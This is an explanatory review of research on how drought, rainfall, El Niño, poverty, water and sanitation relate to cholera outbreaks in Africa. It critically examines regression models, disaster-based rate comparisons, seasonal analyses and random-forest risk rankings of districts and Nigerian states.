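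Extra rain can raise or lower the risk of cholera. The epidemiologist Sean Moore, quoted in *El Niño shifts cholera burden onto East Africa* (McSweeney, 2017), says that more rain may flood the sewers in dry areas, while in wet areas it may make little difference or even dilute the bacteria in water that is already contaminated. A regression model with a single coefficient for rainfall averages these opposite effects and may show no effect.

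Poverty largely determines whether bad weather leads to an epidemic. Charnley and colleagues note that droughts in the United States and Europe do not lead to large cholera outbreaks, because sanitation and hygiene there are generally good.

### Measuring drought, water and poverty

Drought can mean a lack of rain, dry soil or low rivers, and Charnley and colleagues tried measures of each. They used the Palmer Drought Severity Index (PDSI) for a lack of rain. For dry soil, they used soil moisture and potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited. For rivers and reserves, they used runoff and freshwater withdrawal, the amount people take from rivers, lakes and the ground.

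The PDSI compares the moisture in a place with what is normal there at that time of year. It comes from a simple water budget, in which rain adds water, and evaporation and runoff remove it. Zero is normal, −4 is extreme drought and +4 is extreme wetness. In the original formula, the value for a month is

PDSI = 0.897 × last month's PDSI + *Z*/3,

where *Z* is the month's own departure from normal moisture. About half the effect of one dry month is still in the index six months later. The PDSI therefore suits long droughts but reacts slowly to a sudden flood. Because it is relative to local conditions, a value of −2 also means much less water in the Sahel than in the Congo basin.

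Charnley and colleagues averaged the Palmer Drought Severity Index (PDSI) over each country and year. If half of a country has a PDSI of −3 and the other half +3, the country's average is zero, although one half is in drought and the other is very wet.

The poverty measure is the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day. Most of the water and sanitation figures are also shares of the population. "Basic" drinking water comes from a protected source within a 30-minute round trip, including the queue, and "basic" sanitation is a decent toilet that the household does not share. These figures are a poor guide to whether the water was clean in a given week, and they change slowly, so they are more useful for comparing countries than for comparing months.

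### Which conditions went with national outbreaks

Charnley and colleagues set out to measure the effect of drought on cholera outbreaks across Africa while allowing for poverty and other conditions. They used WHO's yearly case counts for mainland countries and Madagascar from 2000 to 2016. They counted a country as having an outbreak in any year when it reported more than one case or death, and they treated years without data as years without an outbreak. This definition does not distinguish two cases from 50,000, but the team chose it to reduce the effect of differences in reporting between countries.

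They began with 19 covariates and narrowed them down in three steps. First, they tested each covariate alone and kept those with a p-value below 0.1. (The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real link.) This removed six, including runoff, malnutrition and economic output.

Next, they looked for pairs of covariates with a correlation above 0.75, so that no two would measure nearly the same thing. Only soil moisture and the PDSI were that similar. The rule was to keep the one more strongly correlated with outbreaks. Soil moisture looks like the better candidate, with a smaller p-value (0.00003 against 0.003) and a higher AUC (0.69 against 0.58), but the PDSI went into the final model. Finally, a stepwise search added and removed covariates, using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises each extra covariate, until five remained.

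The model is a generalised linear model. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*η* = *β*₀ + *β*₁(PDSI) + *β*₂(log population) + *β*₃(temperature) + *β*₄(poverty) + *β*₅(withdrawal)

P(outbreak) = exp(−exp(−*η*)).

The second line is the usual form of the "log–log" link that the team used, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each coefficient's practical effect is easier to see in the example of a country that starts with a 50 per cent chance of an outbreak.

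| Covariate | Coefficient | p-value | Example change | New chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDSI | −0.093 | 0.051 | 2 points drier | 56% |
| Population (log) | 1.313 | < 0.001 | Population doubles (natural logarithm) | 76% |
| Average temperature | 0.093 | 0.0001 | 1 °C warmer | 53% |
| Poverty | 0.033 | < 0.001 | 10 percentage points more | 61% |
| Freshwater withdrawal per person | −0.0024 | < 0.001 | 100 m³ a year more | 41% |

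Charnley and colleagues call drought a significant risk factor, but its p-value is just above the usual limit of 0.05, and it is by far the weakest of the five. The model also treats each year in a country as a separate observation, although successive years resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. When the team checked for this, a country code did not pass their selection test, and the calendar year was no longer significant once they allowed for the similarity of successive years.

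The direction of the drought effect is also less certain than it looks. When the team tested each covariate alone, the other four inputs had the opposite signs to those in the final model. Larger populations, higher temperatures and more poverty seem to go with fewer outbreaks, and better access to drinking water with more. It is hard to believe that a more populous country is less likely to report two cases, so these coefficients may describe the chance of having no outbreak. If so, the drought coefficient in these tests also needs reversing, which would mean that wetter countries and years had more outbreaks before the model accounted for the other inputs. The rainfall coefficient would need reversing too, although Charnley and colleagues cite its negative sign as support for a link with drought.

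The final model has an AUC of 0.78 and an R² of 0.28, so it explains roughly a quarter of the variation. Poverty alone has an AUC of 0.70 and drought alone 0.58. The team left out observations one at a time only to compare the model with a version that accounted for year and country, and found no appreciable difference. This test, like a random split, is easier than forecasting later years.

### Cholera in 2070 under three scenarios

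Charnley and colleagues then changed the inputs to project outbreaks up to 2070. For temperature, they used three standard greenhouse gas pathways, with the least warming under RCP4.5 and the most under RCP8.5.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature pathway | RCP4.5 | RCP6.0 | RCP8.5 |
| Drought | Stays at the 2000–2016 average | Between the other two | Each country's trend since 1850 continues |
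| Poverty | Halved by 2030, gone by 2070 | Halved by 2050, gone by 2070 | Halved by 2070 |
| Freshwater withdrawal from 2050 | 20% higher | 10% higher | 5% higher |
| Average chance of an outbreak | Falls | Falls | Rises slightly |

In a few countries that already use much of their water, such as Sudan and Morocco, withdrawal falls by those percentages instead. Population grows at the same rate in all three scenarios. By 2070, outbreaks are significantly more common in scenario 3 than in the other two, whose margins of error overlap.

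The coefficients show why development could offset the added risk from the climate. A two-point drop in the PDSI raises *η* by 0.19, and a fall in poverty of just under six percentage points cancels that. If poverty in a country falls from 40 to 20 per cent, *η* drops by 0.65, which more than offsets the 0.37 added by a two-point drop in the PDSI together with 2 °C of warming. This makes physical sense because a drought brings little cholera to people who still have safe water and working toilets.

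This result depends on assumptions about poverty that are hard to check. The poverty coefficient probably comes largely from differences between poor countries and less poor ones. Using it in a projection assumes that a country that grows richer will come to resemble countries that are already richer. Charnley and colleagues suspect that poverty also stands in for sanitation, hygiene and drinking water, none of which remained in the model. If so, higher incomes without new pipes and toilets might bring less benefit than the model predicts. Poverty falls by at least half even in scenario 3, and they acknowledge that they did not consider a future in which poverty or access to water gets worse.

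They also tested drought alone, holding the other inputs at their 2016 levels. Lowering the PDSI by two points raised the average chance of an outbreak across the continent by only about 0.06. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria remained at high risk in every scenario. The outbreak label may partly explain this, because countries that report cholera almost every year will still be labelled as having an outbreak even if their cases fall by 90%. The projections therefore don't show whether epidemics there would become smaller.

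### Outbreaks that began during droughts and floods

Rieckmann, Tamason and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Droughts and Floods and Their Association with Cholera Outbreaks*, counted how often cholera outbreaks began during registered disasters in 41 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2010. They used an international disaster database that includes events that killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for international help.

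The team counted an outbreak as beginning during a drought or flood if it started in the same region while the disaster was under way or in the month after. Because most disasters affect only part of a country, they weighted each disaster's duration by the share of the population affected. For example, a year-long drought that affected a tenth of the population counted as 0.1 country-years.

| | Drought | Flood | Neither |
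|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 118 | 515 | – |
| Cholera outbreaks that began then | 35 | 34 | 217 |
| Outbreaks per disaster | 0.30 | 0.07 | – |
| Weighted country-years | 31.1 | 0.9 | 829 |
| Outbreaks per weighted country-year | 1.1 | 38 | 0.26 |
| Rate compared with neither | 4.3 times | 144 times | 1 |

Ten outbreaks appear under both drought and flood. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 2.9 to 7.2 for the drought ratio and 101 to 208 for the flood ratio. Outbreaks were more common per drought than per flood mainly because droughts last longer, a median of 1.2 years compared with about two months for floods.

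The very high ratio for floods depends on the weighting. All 515 floods add up to less than one country-year, because each affected few people for a short time. But an outbreak anywhere in the same region counts in full, even if it began among people the flood did not reach. If each flood instead counted as affecting the whole country for two months, the rate would be roughly 0.4 outbreaks per country-year, close to the overall average of 0.32. That calculation makes the rate too low, because it still leaves out outbreaks elsewhere in the country. The true ratio is probably between the two. Rieckmann and colleagues acknowledge that using separate sources for the affected population and the location may have influenced their estimates.

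They also note that aid agencies bring cholera tests after a disaster and so may find outbreaks that would otherwise go unnoticed. They respond that the results were similar across regions and levels of development, although the drought ratio was not significant in West Africa or in the most developed group of countries. When they compared each country only with itself at other times, the ratios were 5.4 for drought and 145 for floods. This comparison rules out fixed differences between countries as the explanation, but not better detection during disasters.

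Of the 276 outbreaks, 217 began outside any registered drought or flood, so an agency that prepared for cholera only during these disasters would have been ready for 21 per cent of outbreaks. About 93 per cent of its cholera warnings based on floods would have been false alarms, which is acceptable only if the preparations are cheap.

### Water, sanitation and temperature in 13 countries

Girotto, Behzadian and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of environmental factors influencing endemic cholera risks in sub-Saharan Africa*, studied the conditions that keep cholera coming back and left out disasters. They used yearly case counts from 2000 to 2017 for 13 countries with regular outbreaks. They excluded countries with too many years without reports, and any country with a peak more than ten times its usual number of cases. The second rule removed Zimbabwe, whose 2008 and 2009 epidemic is the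 kind of event a ministry would most want to predict.

Each country had its own Poisson regression, a model for counts. The inputs were temperature, rainfall, economic output (GDP) and either access to water or access to sanitation. The last two rose together so closely that one model could not separate their effects.

| When this increased | Countries where cholera risk fell | Countries where it rose | No significant change |
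|---|---|---|---|
| Access to basic water | 8, by 4.2 to 84.1% | 4 | 1 |
| Access to basic sanitation | 9, by 9.8 to 68.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11, by 11 to 250% | 0 |
| Rainfall | 4 | 8 | 1 |

GDP made almost no difference, which surprised the team.

Some countries are large exceptions to the expected pattern, in which cholera falls more where access to water rises more. In Somalia, the share of people with basic water rose from 20 to 52 per cent, but the average yearly rate of cholera nearly doubled, from 7.9 to 15 cases per 10,000 people. Girotto and colleagues attribute this to the long absence of an effective central government. In Nigeria, access rose from 48 to 71 per cent and the cholera rate did not change. In Benin, access rose by only five points and cholera fell by 90 per cent. Mozambique fits the pattern better, as access rose from 20 to 56 per cent and cholera fell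 from 16 to 1.6 cases per 10,000.

With at most 18 yearly values per country, the regressions cannot reliably separate the effect of water from that of anything else that changed steadily over the same period, such as health care or roads. A Poisson model also assumes that counts vary no more than chance would produce. Cholera counts usually vary far more, so the model's confidence intervals are too narrow. This may explain why every country had a significant result for temperature. Girotto and colleagues call the limitations of their study "severe" and warn against drawing conclusions about individuals or districts from national figures. They would have preferred to model smaller areas but could not get the cholera data.

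Despite their different methods, these studies agree that cholera is more common where people are poor or lack safe water, and that it generally increases with temperature. National economic output is a poor predictor, and it also failed Charnley and colleagues' first test, perhaps because it does not show how many people are poor. The studies agree much less about rain. Charnley and colleagues link outbreaks to dry conditions, and Rieckmann and colleagues link them to both drought and flood. In most of Girotto and colleagues' countries, wetter years had more cholera. These findings can all be true because the studies cover different places and measure different things. If they are, no single rule about rainfall will work for the whole continent.

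### El Niño moved cases between regions

Forecasters can predict El Niño earlier than most weather, usually 6 to 12 months ahead according to Justin Lessler, who helped study its effect on cholera, in Healio's *El Niño causes geographical shift in cholera incidence in Africa* (2017). El Niño tends to bring more rain to East Africa and less to southern Africa and parts of West Africa and the Sahel.

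Moore, Azman and colleagues (2017), in *El Niño and the shifting geography of cholera in Africa*, combined more than 17,000 yearly records from 2000 to 2014, covering over 3,000 places that ranged in size from neighbourhoods to countries. They used a statistical model to estimate cholera from these records on a grid of squares 20 kilometres wide, then compared years with and without El Niño.

Africa averaged 215,546 cholera cases in El Niño years and 209,791 in other years, a difference of less than 3 per cent. But mainland East Africa had 48,670 more cases in El Niño years, and southern Africa had 31,598 fewer. In the areas most sensitive to El Niño, incidence rose from 1.1 to 3.3 cases per 10,000 people. A forecast for the whole continent would miss this shift, which could matter a great deal to an agency deciding where to store supplies.

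Cholera incidence rose in the parts of East Africa that became wetter, but also in some areas that became drier, so increased rainfall alone does not explain the pattern. The evidence also comes from only four El Niño events, two weak and two moderate, and having thousands of records from them does not make up for the small number of events. Moore and colleagues used national reports going back to 1980 to study a longer period. In those reports, the increases were concentrated in Tanzania and Kenya, a narrower area than on the detailed maps.

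Other evidence partly supports the pattern. Cholera around the lakes of the eastern Congo and its neighbours increased greatly in El Niño years and fell or held steady in between, according to *Dynamics of Cholera Outbreaks in Great Lakes Region of Africa, 1978–2008*. The strong El Niño of 2015–16 came after Moore and colleagues' data ended. McSweeney reports that it brought floods to East Africa and that cholera followed in Tanzania, Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia, with more than 24,000 cases in Tanzania. This fits the prediction, but a single event is only weak evidence for it.

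Researchers at WHO's regional office for Africa found no reliable effect of El Niño on cholera in 2022 and 2023. Their paper, *Cholera trends in the WHO African region* (Ramadan, Olayinka and colleagues, 2026), reports slightly less cholera when the Pacific was warmer, but the result disappeared in other versions of the model. This does not contradict Moore and colleagues, because the period was short and an average over all countries would hide any shift in cholera from one region to another.

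### The cholera season

Rain also helps explain when in the year cholera occurs. Perez-Saez, Lessler and colleagues (2022), in *The seasonality of cholera in sub-Saharan Africa*, analysed 236,741 records from 34 countries. They estimated how likely each area was, in each calendar month, to have more cholera than its average for 2010 to 2016. They found a cholera season in 24 of the countries, which hold about 86 per cent of the region's population. In half of these, the season differed between parts of the country.

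Cholera risk is usually highest from July to October in West Africa and the Sahel, and from December to April in southern Africa and Mozambique. The far north of Cameroon has one of the strongest seasonal patterns, with the odds of above-average cholera in October ten times their yearly average (uncertainty range 4.3 to 20). Elsewhere the pattern is often weak. Most people live in areas where the three months around the peak account for 30 to 50 per cent of the year's risk, compared with 25 per cent if there were no seasonal pattern.

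In the countries where cholera is seasonal, 71.6 per cent of areas had a correlation of 0.5 or more between cholera and rainfall. The correlations with temperature and flooding were weaker, and were positive in some areas and negative in others. The team takes the temperature result as evidence that growth of the bacterium in lakes and coastal water is not the main driver, because cholera should then follow temperature over wide areas. The temperature result also casts some doubt on the temperature effects that Charnley and Girotto and their colleagues found in yearly national data.

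Perez-Saez and colleagues warn against reading their correlations as cause and effect. They compared the average yearly cycles of cholera and rain. Many other things follow the same cycle, including farm work, travel and other causes of diarrhoea. A match between the two cycles shows when cholera is likely in a normal year, but it does not show that an unusually wet year will be worse. A ministry can already use the seasonal pattern to time vaccination and stock its clinics. The pattern also provides a baseline for forecasts that use weather data.

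### From association to forecast

National averages are a serious obstacle to prediction. In the north of Cameroon, cases tend to peak in the rainy season from July to September. In the far south, the same months bring the heaviest rain and the fewest cases, according to *Cholera in Cameroon, 2000-2012*. A national model of Cameroon might find no link between rain and cholera, even though both regions have a clear one. Charnley and colleagues say the next step is to use finer data and models that allow an effect to change direction. Unlike random forests, their own model assumes that an increase in a given variable always moves the risk in the same direction.

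Incomplete reporting also affects the models. Charnley and colleagues cite an optimistic estimate that only 5 to 10 per cent of cholera cases reach the official figures, and note that governments may hide outbreaks to protect trade and tourism. They counted missing years as free of cholera, as was done with missing weeks in the Congolese panel. They defend this choice with a separate analysis and say that removing those years left too few data to select covariates.

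A study by Ramadan and colleagues shows that even a strong association may add little to a forecast. They compared weekly cases in 17 countries during and outside extreme weather in 2022 and 2023, allowing for the season and for fixed differences between countries. Cholera incidence was 3.9 times as high during or soon after a tropical cyclone, 1.9 times as high during floods and 3.9 times as high during droughts. All three results had p-values below 0.001, but only the cyclone result remained significant when the team allowed for the similarity of weeks within the same country.

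The whole model, including the country and season terms, had a pseudo-R² of 0.13, where 0 means the model fits no better than a single average rate. Extreme weather can account for only part of that modest improvement. The drought measure is also questionable because it marks weeks in which a country had a food crisis. War and high prices cause food crises too, and both can spread cholera even when there is no drought. Ramadan and colleagues did not measure conflict, displacement or access to water, and they caution that their results do not show causation.

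The systematic review *The association between cholera and weather* found that studies as a whole linked cholera to more rain, higher temperatures and floods, but none of these links remained significant among the studies that reported their results completely. This could mean that researchers tend to leave out null results, or that too few complete studies were left to detect the links. *Assessment of water scarcity as a risk factor for cholera outbreaks* estimates that the odds of an outbreak were about three times as high in drought conditions, but this is imprecise. The confidence interval runs from 0.95 to 9.88, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

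Later studies with finer data have begun to show how much warning the weather might give. *Spatial-temporal analysis of climate and socioeconomic conditions on cholera incidence in Mozambique* (Armando, Rocklöv and colleagues, 2024) used monthly cases in 11 provinces from 2000 to 2018. Its model allowed the effect of weather to change direction and to appear up to six months later. The risk of cholera was 57 per cent higher with 223 millimetres of rain in a month than with 77 millimetres. The abstract places this increase one month after the rain, but the detailed results place it in the same month, followed by a 46 per cent increase a month later. An effect in the same month would leave little time to act on a warning. The effect of heavy rain had disappeared after three to five months.

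Dry conditions had a slower effect in Mozambique. Cholera risk was 62 per cent higher four months after a month of low humidity and 22 per cent higher three months after one with sparse vegetation. A dry spell followed by heavy rain might therefore be more dangerous than either alone, which would help reconcile the drought and rainfall studies. *The African Cholera Risk Early Warning System (ACREWS)*, a NASA-funded project by Zaitchik, Perez-Saez and colleagues, lists rain after dry conditions as a question to investigate. Armando and colleagues suggest that the delays they found could support an early warning system, but the associations would still need testing on data from later years.

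The choice of districts can also make weather seem like a better predictor of cholera than it is. *Integrating Surveillance and Climate Data for Cholera Early Warning in Ethiopia* compares weekly rainfall and temperature with cases in 13 districts. The researchers chose the districts partly for their recent cholera cases, and all of them had outbreaks in 2023 and 2024. Data from these districts can help show when cases rise in affected areas, but not how many false alarms the same weather would trigger in districts without cholera.

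Zaitchik and colleagues have turned the seasonal estimates into an online tool, which GTFCC welcomed as a way to time vaccination campaigns. When they described the project, its vaccination advice did not yet account for changing weather. They planned to add this and to study the meteorological drivers of cholera across Africa.

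## Random forests that rank districts by risk

A random forest consists of many decision trees that sort districts into groups through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether more than a quarter of people have piped water. The shape of each effect is estimated from the data, whereas researchers fitting a regression model have to choose a shape in advance, such as a straight line. Researchers have used random forests to identify the African districts with the most cholera and to estimate how fast the disease was spreading in Nigerian states.

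### Growing the trees

Suppose piped water reaches 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55, 60 and 75 per cent of people in ten districts, and cholera incidence is high in those at 5, 8, 12 and 20 per cent. The algorithm tries a dividing line halfway between each pair of neighbouring values and measures how mixed the two groups are. A common measure is Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of high-incidence districts in a group. It is 0 when either all or none of the districts in a group have high incidence, and 0.5 when half do. For all ten districts together, it is 0.48. The table shows three of the nine possible lines, with each group's impurity weighted by the number of districts in the group.

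| Line drawn at | High-incidence districts below it | High-incidence districts above it | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.16 |
| 47.5% | 4 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 0.34 |

The line at 25 per cent leaves the groups least mixed, so it becomes the first split. The algorithm then looks for a split among the five districts below the line, using piped water or any other covariate. If the one district there without an outbreak has sewers and the other four do not, a split on sewers separates it from them. The algorithm stops splitting a group when all its districts have the same outcome or it is too small to divide. A new district gets the prediction of whichever final group it falls into.

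A single tree is unstable. Removing the district at 20 per cent, for example, would move the best first split from 25 to 13.5 per cent. A random forest reduces this instability by combining many different trees. Each tree is fitted to its own random sample of districts, drawn with replacement, so some districts appear more than once and about 37 per cent do not appear at all. At each split, the algorithm can choose only from a few randomly selected covariates, which keeps one strong covariate from dominating every tree. A district's risk score is the share of trees that class it as high-incidence, so a district classed that way by 320 of 500 trees scores 0.64. Sorting the districts by score gives the ranking.

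A forest can also predict a number, such as cases per 1,000 people. Each tree then gives the average value for the training districts in the final group, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. A forest therefore cannot predict a value higher than the highest in its training data, which is a drawback when projecting conditions worse than those on record.

### Water and sanitation in 4,146 districts

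In *Water, Sanitation, and Cholera in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Sikder, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) tested how well water and sanitation alone could predict where cholera was common. They divided 40 countries into 4,146 districts and averaged all their data over 2010 to 2016. Four of their eight measures give the share of people who drink piped water, water from other improved sources such as boreholes, water from unimproved sources such as unprotected wells, and surface water from rivers or lakes. The other four give the share who use sewers or septic tanks, other improved toilets, unimproved latrines, or no toilet at all.

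They first examined the measures one at a time. Across districts, each extra percentage point of people with piped or other improved water was associated with 3.5 per cent less cholera, or about 30 per cent less for ten points. Each extra point with sewers or septic tanks was associated with 5.2 per cent less. Across whole countries, only piped or other improved water had a statistically significant association, with 7.0 per cent less cholera per point.

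The team left unimproved water and unimproved latrines out of the forests and regrouped the remaining variables into six overlapping inputs. A regression forest predicted each district's average incidence and explained 37 per cent of the variation. A classification forest sorted districts into high-incidence and other. A district counted as high-incidence if more than 10 per cent of its people, or more than 100,000 people, lived in 20-kilometre squares with over one case per 1,000 people a year. Only 309 districts qualified.

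The team tested the forests by omitting one district at a time, training on the others and predicting the omitted one. They oversampled the high-incidence districts separately in each round, so the training data should not have contained copies of the omitted district. The classification forest had an AUC of 0.81 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.83), which the team calls moderate.

The AUC fell to 0.71 when the analysis was limited to the 25 countries with at least one high-incidence district. Part of the forest's success therefore came from separating countries with almost no cholera, such as Gabon, from badly affected ones, such as Sierra Leone. A health ministry needs to distinguish between districts within its own country, which is harder, and 0.71 is the better guide to how well the forest would do that.

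### Why ruling districts out looks easier

Sikder and colleagues emphasise the forest's negative predictive value, the share of districts predicted not to have high incidence that did not have it. The value was between 93 and 100 per cent at every threshold they tried. They suggest using water and sanitation data to screen out districts that are unlikely to need a detailed assessment.

But 3,837 of the 4,146 districts did not have high incidence, so classifying every district that way would be right 92.5 per cent of the time, which is the bottom of the forest's range. The forest's contribution is clearer at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, where it missed 28.5 per cent of the high-incidence districts and wrongly flagged 26.0 per cent of the others. Applied to the district totals, those rates give roughly these numbers:

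| | High incidence | Not high | Share with high incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 221 | 998 | 18.1% |
| Cleared | 88 | 2,839 | 3.0% |
| All districts | 309 | 3,837 | 7.5% |

The forest's negative predictive value is 97 per cent and its precision only 18 per cent, almost entirely because so few districts have high incidence. Its flags and clearances are about equally informative. A flagged district is 2.4 times as likely as the average district to have high incidence, and a cleared district is 2.5 times less likely. If half of all districts had high incidence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 73 per cent and a negative predictive value of 72 per cent.

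There may also be a real difference between the extremes. A district where almost everyone has piped water and sewers is unlikely to have much cholera, but one with bad water will have cholera only if the bacterium arrives. Screening could save work, since the forest ruled out 71 per cent of districts at this threshold. But a planner who ignored all of them would miss 88 high-incidence districts, more than a quarter of the total.

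At the strictest thresholds, precision rose as high as 98.6 per cent. The forest must have flagged at least 69 districts to reach that figure, and been wrong about roughly one in 70. This is surprisingly good for a model built on six measures of water and toilets. Leakage from neighbouring districts, which stayed in the training data, may have helped.

### Predicting a map from its own ingredients

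The cholera figures that the forest predicted were themselves estimates. *Mapping the burden of cholera in sub-Saharan Africa and implications for control* (Lessler, Moore and colleagues, 2018) produced them by combining 279 sets of case reports into a map of 20-kilometre squares. Where reports were missing or covered a large area, its model estimated local incidence from neighbouring squares and five covariates, including access to improved water and access to improved sanitation.

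The test is therefore partly circular. If the map assigns more cholera to an unmonitored district because of its poor water access, a forest that uses water access can reproduce that assumption, and its prediction will be counted as correct. The case reports covered 2,283 locations, some of them inside others, while the map covered 3,751 districts, so well over a thousand districts had no report of their own. Testing the forest only on districts with their own case counts would largely avoid the problem.

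The high-incidence label is also uncertain. Lessler and colleagues classed 4.0 per cent of districts as high-incidence, with a range from 1.7 to 16.8 per cent. Sikder and colleagues used the same map and much the same definition but slightly different district boundaries, and got 7.5 per cent. A forest's predictive values cannot be more certain than the labels used to calculate them. The water and sanitation figures also come from a model, based on sparse surveys, and they measure access to taps and toilets rather than their use.

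### Ranking by past cholera alone

A ministry with good records could rank its districts by past incidence instead of using a random forest. *The projected impact of geographic targeting of oral cholera vaccination* (Lee, Azman and colleagues, 2019) simulated vaccination campaigns from 2018 to 2030 that ranked districts in different ways. In the simulations, starting with the districts that had the highest past incidence averted 828,971 cases, or 34 per cent of those expected, compared with 273,939 when starting with the districts with the worst access to improved water and 109,817 when starting with those with the worst sanitation.

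The simulation favours ranking districts by past incidence because it assumes that each place's cholera rate stays at its 2010–2016 average, which makes that ranking a perfect ranking of future incidence too. In reality, the places with the most cholera change over time. Perez-Saez, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Geographical shifting of cholera burden in Africa*, mapped incidence for 2011–2015 and 2016–2020 separately and found that it fell by two-thirds in western Africa, rose by 73 per cent in eastern Africa and doubled in southern Africa. About 135 million people live in districts that went from low incidence (below 1 case per 100,000 people a year) to high (10 or more). Some of the change may come from better reporting, as in Ethiopia.

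A map can quickly become misleading. Lessler and colleagues picked out Ghana as one of five countries for an efficient control programme, but it then went eight years without an outbreak until cholera returned in 2024.

Perez-Saez and colleagues also measured how this instability affects targeting. With perfect knowledge of 2016–2020, a programme for the 100 million people in the worst-affected districts would have reached 66 per cent of cases (63 per cent according to the abstract). If the districts had been chosen by their 2011–2015 incidence, it would have reached 37 per cent. For a programme of 50 million people, the older data were almost as useful as perfect knowledge, so past incidence is most reliable for identifying the very worst-affected districts.

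A crude adjustment is to reduce the 828,971 cases averted in the simulation in the same proportion, from 66 to 37. That leaves about 465,000, still many more than the ranking by water access averted. Neither comparison includes a forest, which combines several measures and should do better than water access alone. Even so, where records are good, past incidence would probably rank districts at least as well as a forest limited to water and sanitation. Sikder and colleagues accept that their measures may not beat past incidence for targeting vaccines. Their forest is more useful where surveillance has been too poor to show which districts have had cholera, although its accuracy is also hardest to check there.

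The newer maps allow a better test of the forest because they rely on case reports and population, with no water or sanitation inputs. A forest trained on the 2011–2015 map could predict the 2016–2020 map without the circularity, and its predictions could be compared with those based on past incidence.

### How fast cholera spread in Nigeria

Other forests predict changes over time. Charnley, Yennan and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of social and environmental extremes on cholera*, tried to predict the reproductive number, *R*, in Nigerian states. This is the average number of new infections that each case causes. Cases increase when *R* is above 1 and decrease when it is below 1. On a given day *t*, it is roughly

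*R* = *I*ₜ / Σ *w*ₛ *I*ₜ₋ₛ,

where *I*ₜ is the number of new cases and *w*ₛ is the share of infections passed on that show up *s* days after the first patient fell ill. The team assumed an average gap of five days and estimated *R* over windows of a month, because estimates from a few cases are unreliable.

The team used only confirmed cases from 2018 and 2019, which left 1,401 of 46,694 cases. Only six states, all in the north, had enough confirmed cases (Adamawa, Bauchi, Borno, Gombe, Katsina and Yobe), and two of these had enough in both years. The share of cases with a positive test also rose from 2 per cent in 2018 to 23 per cent in 2019. If laboratories test more during an outbreak, *R* will appear to rise even if the disease is not spreading faster. The team repeated the analysis with suspected cases included and reports that the results held.

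The researchers tested 21 covariates, including measures of conflict, drought, displacement, poverty, sanitation and health care. To avoid near-duplicates, they sorted these into nine groups of correlated covariates and allowed at most one from each group into the model. The best forest used four inputs: the number of conflict events per month, the PDSI drought index, the share of people with improved sanitation, and the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which combines how many people are poor with how severe their poverty is. The final model included no measure of health care and accounted for floods only through wet values of the PDSI.

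It is unclear how well the forest fits. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the *R* values calculated from cases, which would normally mean that it explained about 76 per cent of the variation. But the reported R², which measures the share of variation explained and is unrelated to *R*, is only 0.32. The RMSE, or typical error, is 0.33, so a state with a predicted *R* of 1.1 could easily have a shrinking outbreak. *Cholera past and future in Nigeria* (Charnley, Yennan and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up using the same four inputs and the same 1,401 cases, reports the same correlation but an R² of 0.51 and an RMSE of 0.17.

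The test may also have been too easy. The team trained the forest on 70 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, but did not mention a cut-off date. If they split the data at random, much of the test data would have leaked into the training data, because monthly windows that start a day apart share almost all their cases.

### Red, amber and green

Charnley and colleagues used the forest to build a traffic-light scheme. They entered different values for the four inputs and coloured each combination red if the predicted *R* was above 1, amber if it was around 1 and green if it was below. They then used the results to estimate roughly where the input values become dangerous.

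| Input | Predicted *R* rose above 1 at |
|---|---|
| Improved sanitation | 50% of people or fewer |
| Poverty (MPI) | Above 0.32 |
| Drought index (PDSI) | About −1.1 |
| Conflict | About 1.6 events a month |

The pattern was fairly consistent for sanitation and poverty. Conflict values varied widely within every colour, and both conflict and the PDSI had opposite effects in different states. Even the limits for sanitation and poverty are not sharp. When *R* was above 1, sanitation access averaged 52.8 per cent and the MPI averaged 0.27, both on the safe side of their limits. The definition of sanitation also matters. The paper gives Nigeria's national access as about 25 per cent, presumably by a stricter definition, and a planner who compared that kind of figure with the 50 per cent limit could colour almost the whole country red.

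The sanitation limit may rest on very few observations. According to the follow-up, the sanitation data have only one figure per year for each of Nigeria's six geopolitical zones. Five of the six states are in the same zone, so the forest would have had just three different sanitation values to train on. A tree can only set a limit between values in its data, so the true limit, if there is one, could be some distance from 50 per cent.

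The team then varied conflict and drought in six states, at first keeping poverty and sanitation fixed. In Borno, going from one conflict event a month to two pushed *R* above 1, and raising sanitation access from 41 to 46 per cent brought it back below 1. In Lagos, Ekiti, Nasarawa and Kwara, which have less poverty and better sanitation, *R* stayed low in both wet and dry conditions. The team concludes that development protects people against the effects of conflict and extreme weather. That is plausible, but Borno was the only one of the six states in the training data. For the others, the scenarios show what the forest predicts for places it was not trained on, and nobody has checked whether cholera follows those predictions.

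The follow-up projected *R* to 2070 under five scenarios. National *R* fell below 1 only in the most optimistic one, which assumed universal sanitation and no poverty or conflict by 2070, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. In the pessimistic scenarios, with up to 50 per cent more poverty and conflict, *R* rose only slightly, and parts of the north improved a little. Charnley and colleagues suggest that averaging across states hid some of the changes. The forest itself is another likely cause, because the northern states were already among the worst in the training data, so making them poorer leaves them in the same final groups with the same predicted *R*. The small increase is therefore weak evidence that worse conditions would do little harm.

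### What importance scores measure

Researchers often rank a forest's inputs by importance. Charnley and colleagues did so by adding up how much each one reduced the error when trees split on it. Drought indices scored highly, yet changing the PDSI barely altered the predicted *R* in some states. This kind of score tends to be higher for inputs with many different values, because they offer more places to split and so more chances of a good split by luck. The PDSI changes every month, whereas the poverty figures have one value per state and year.

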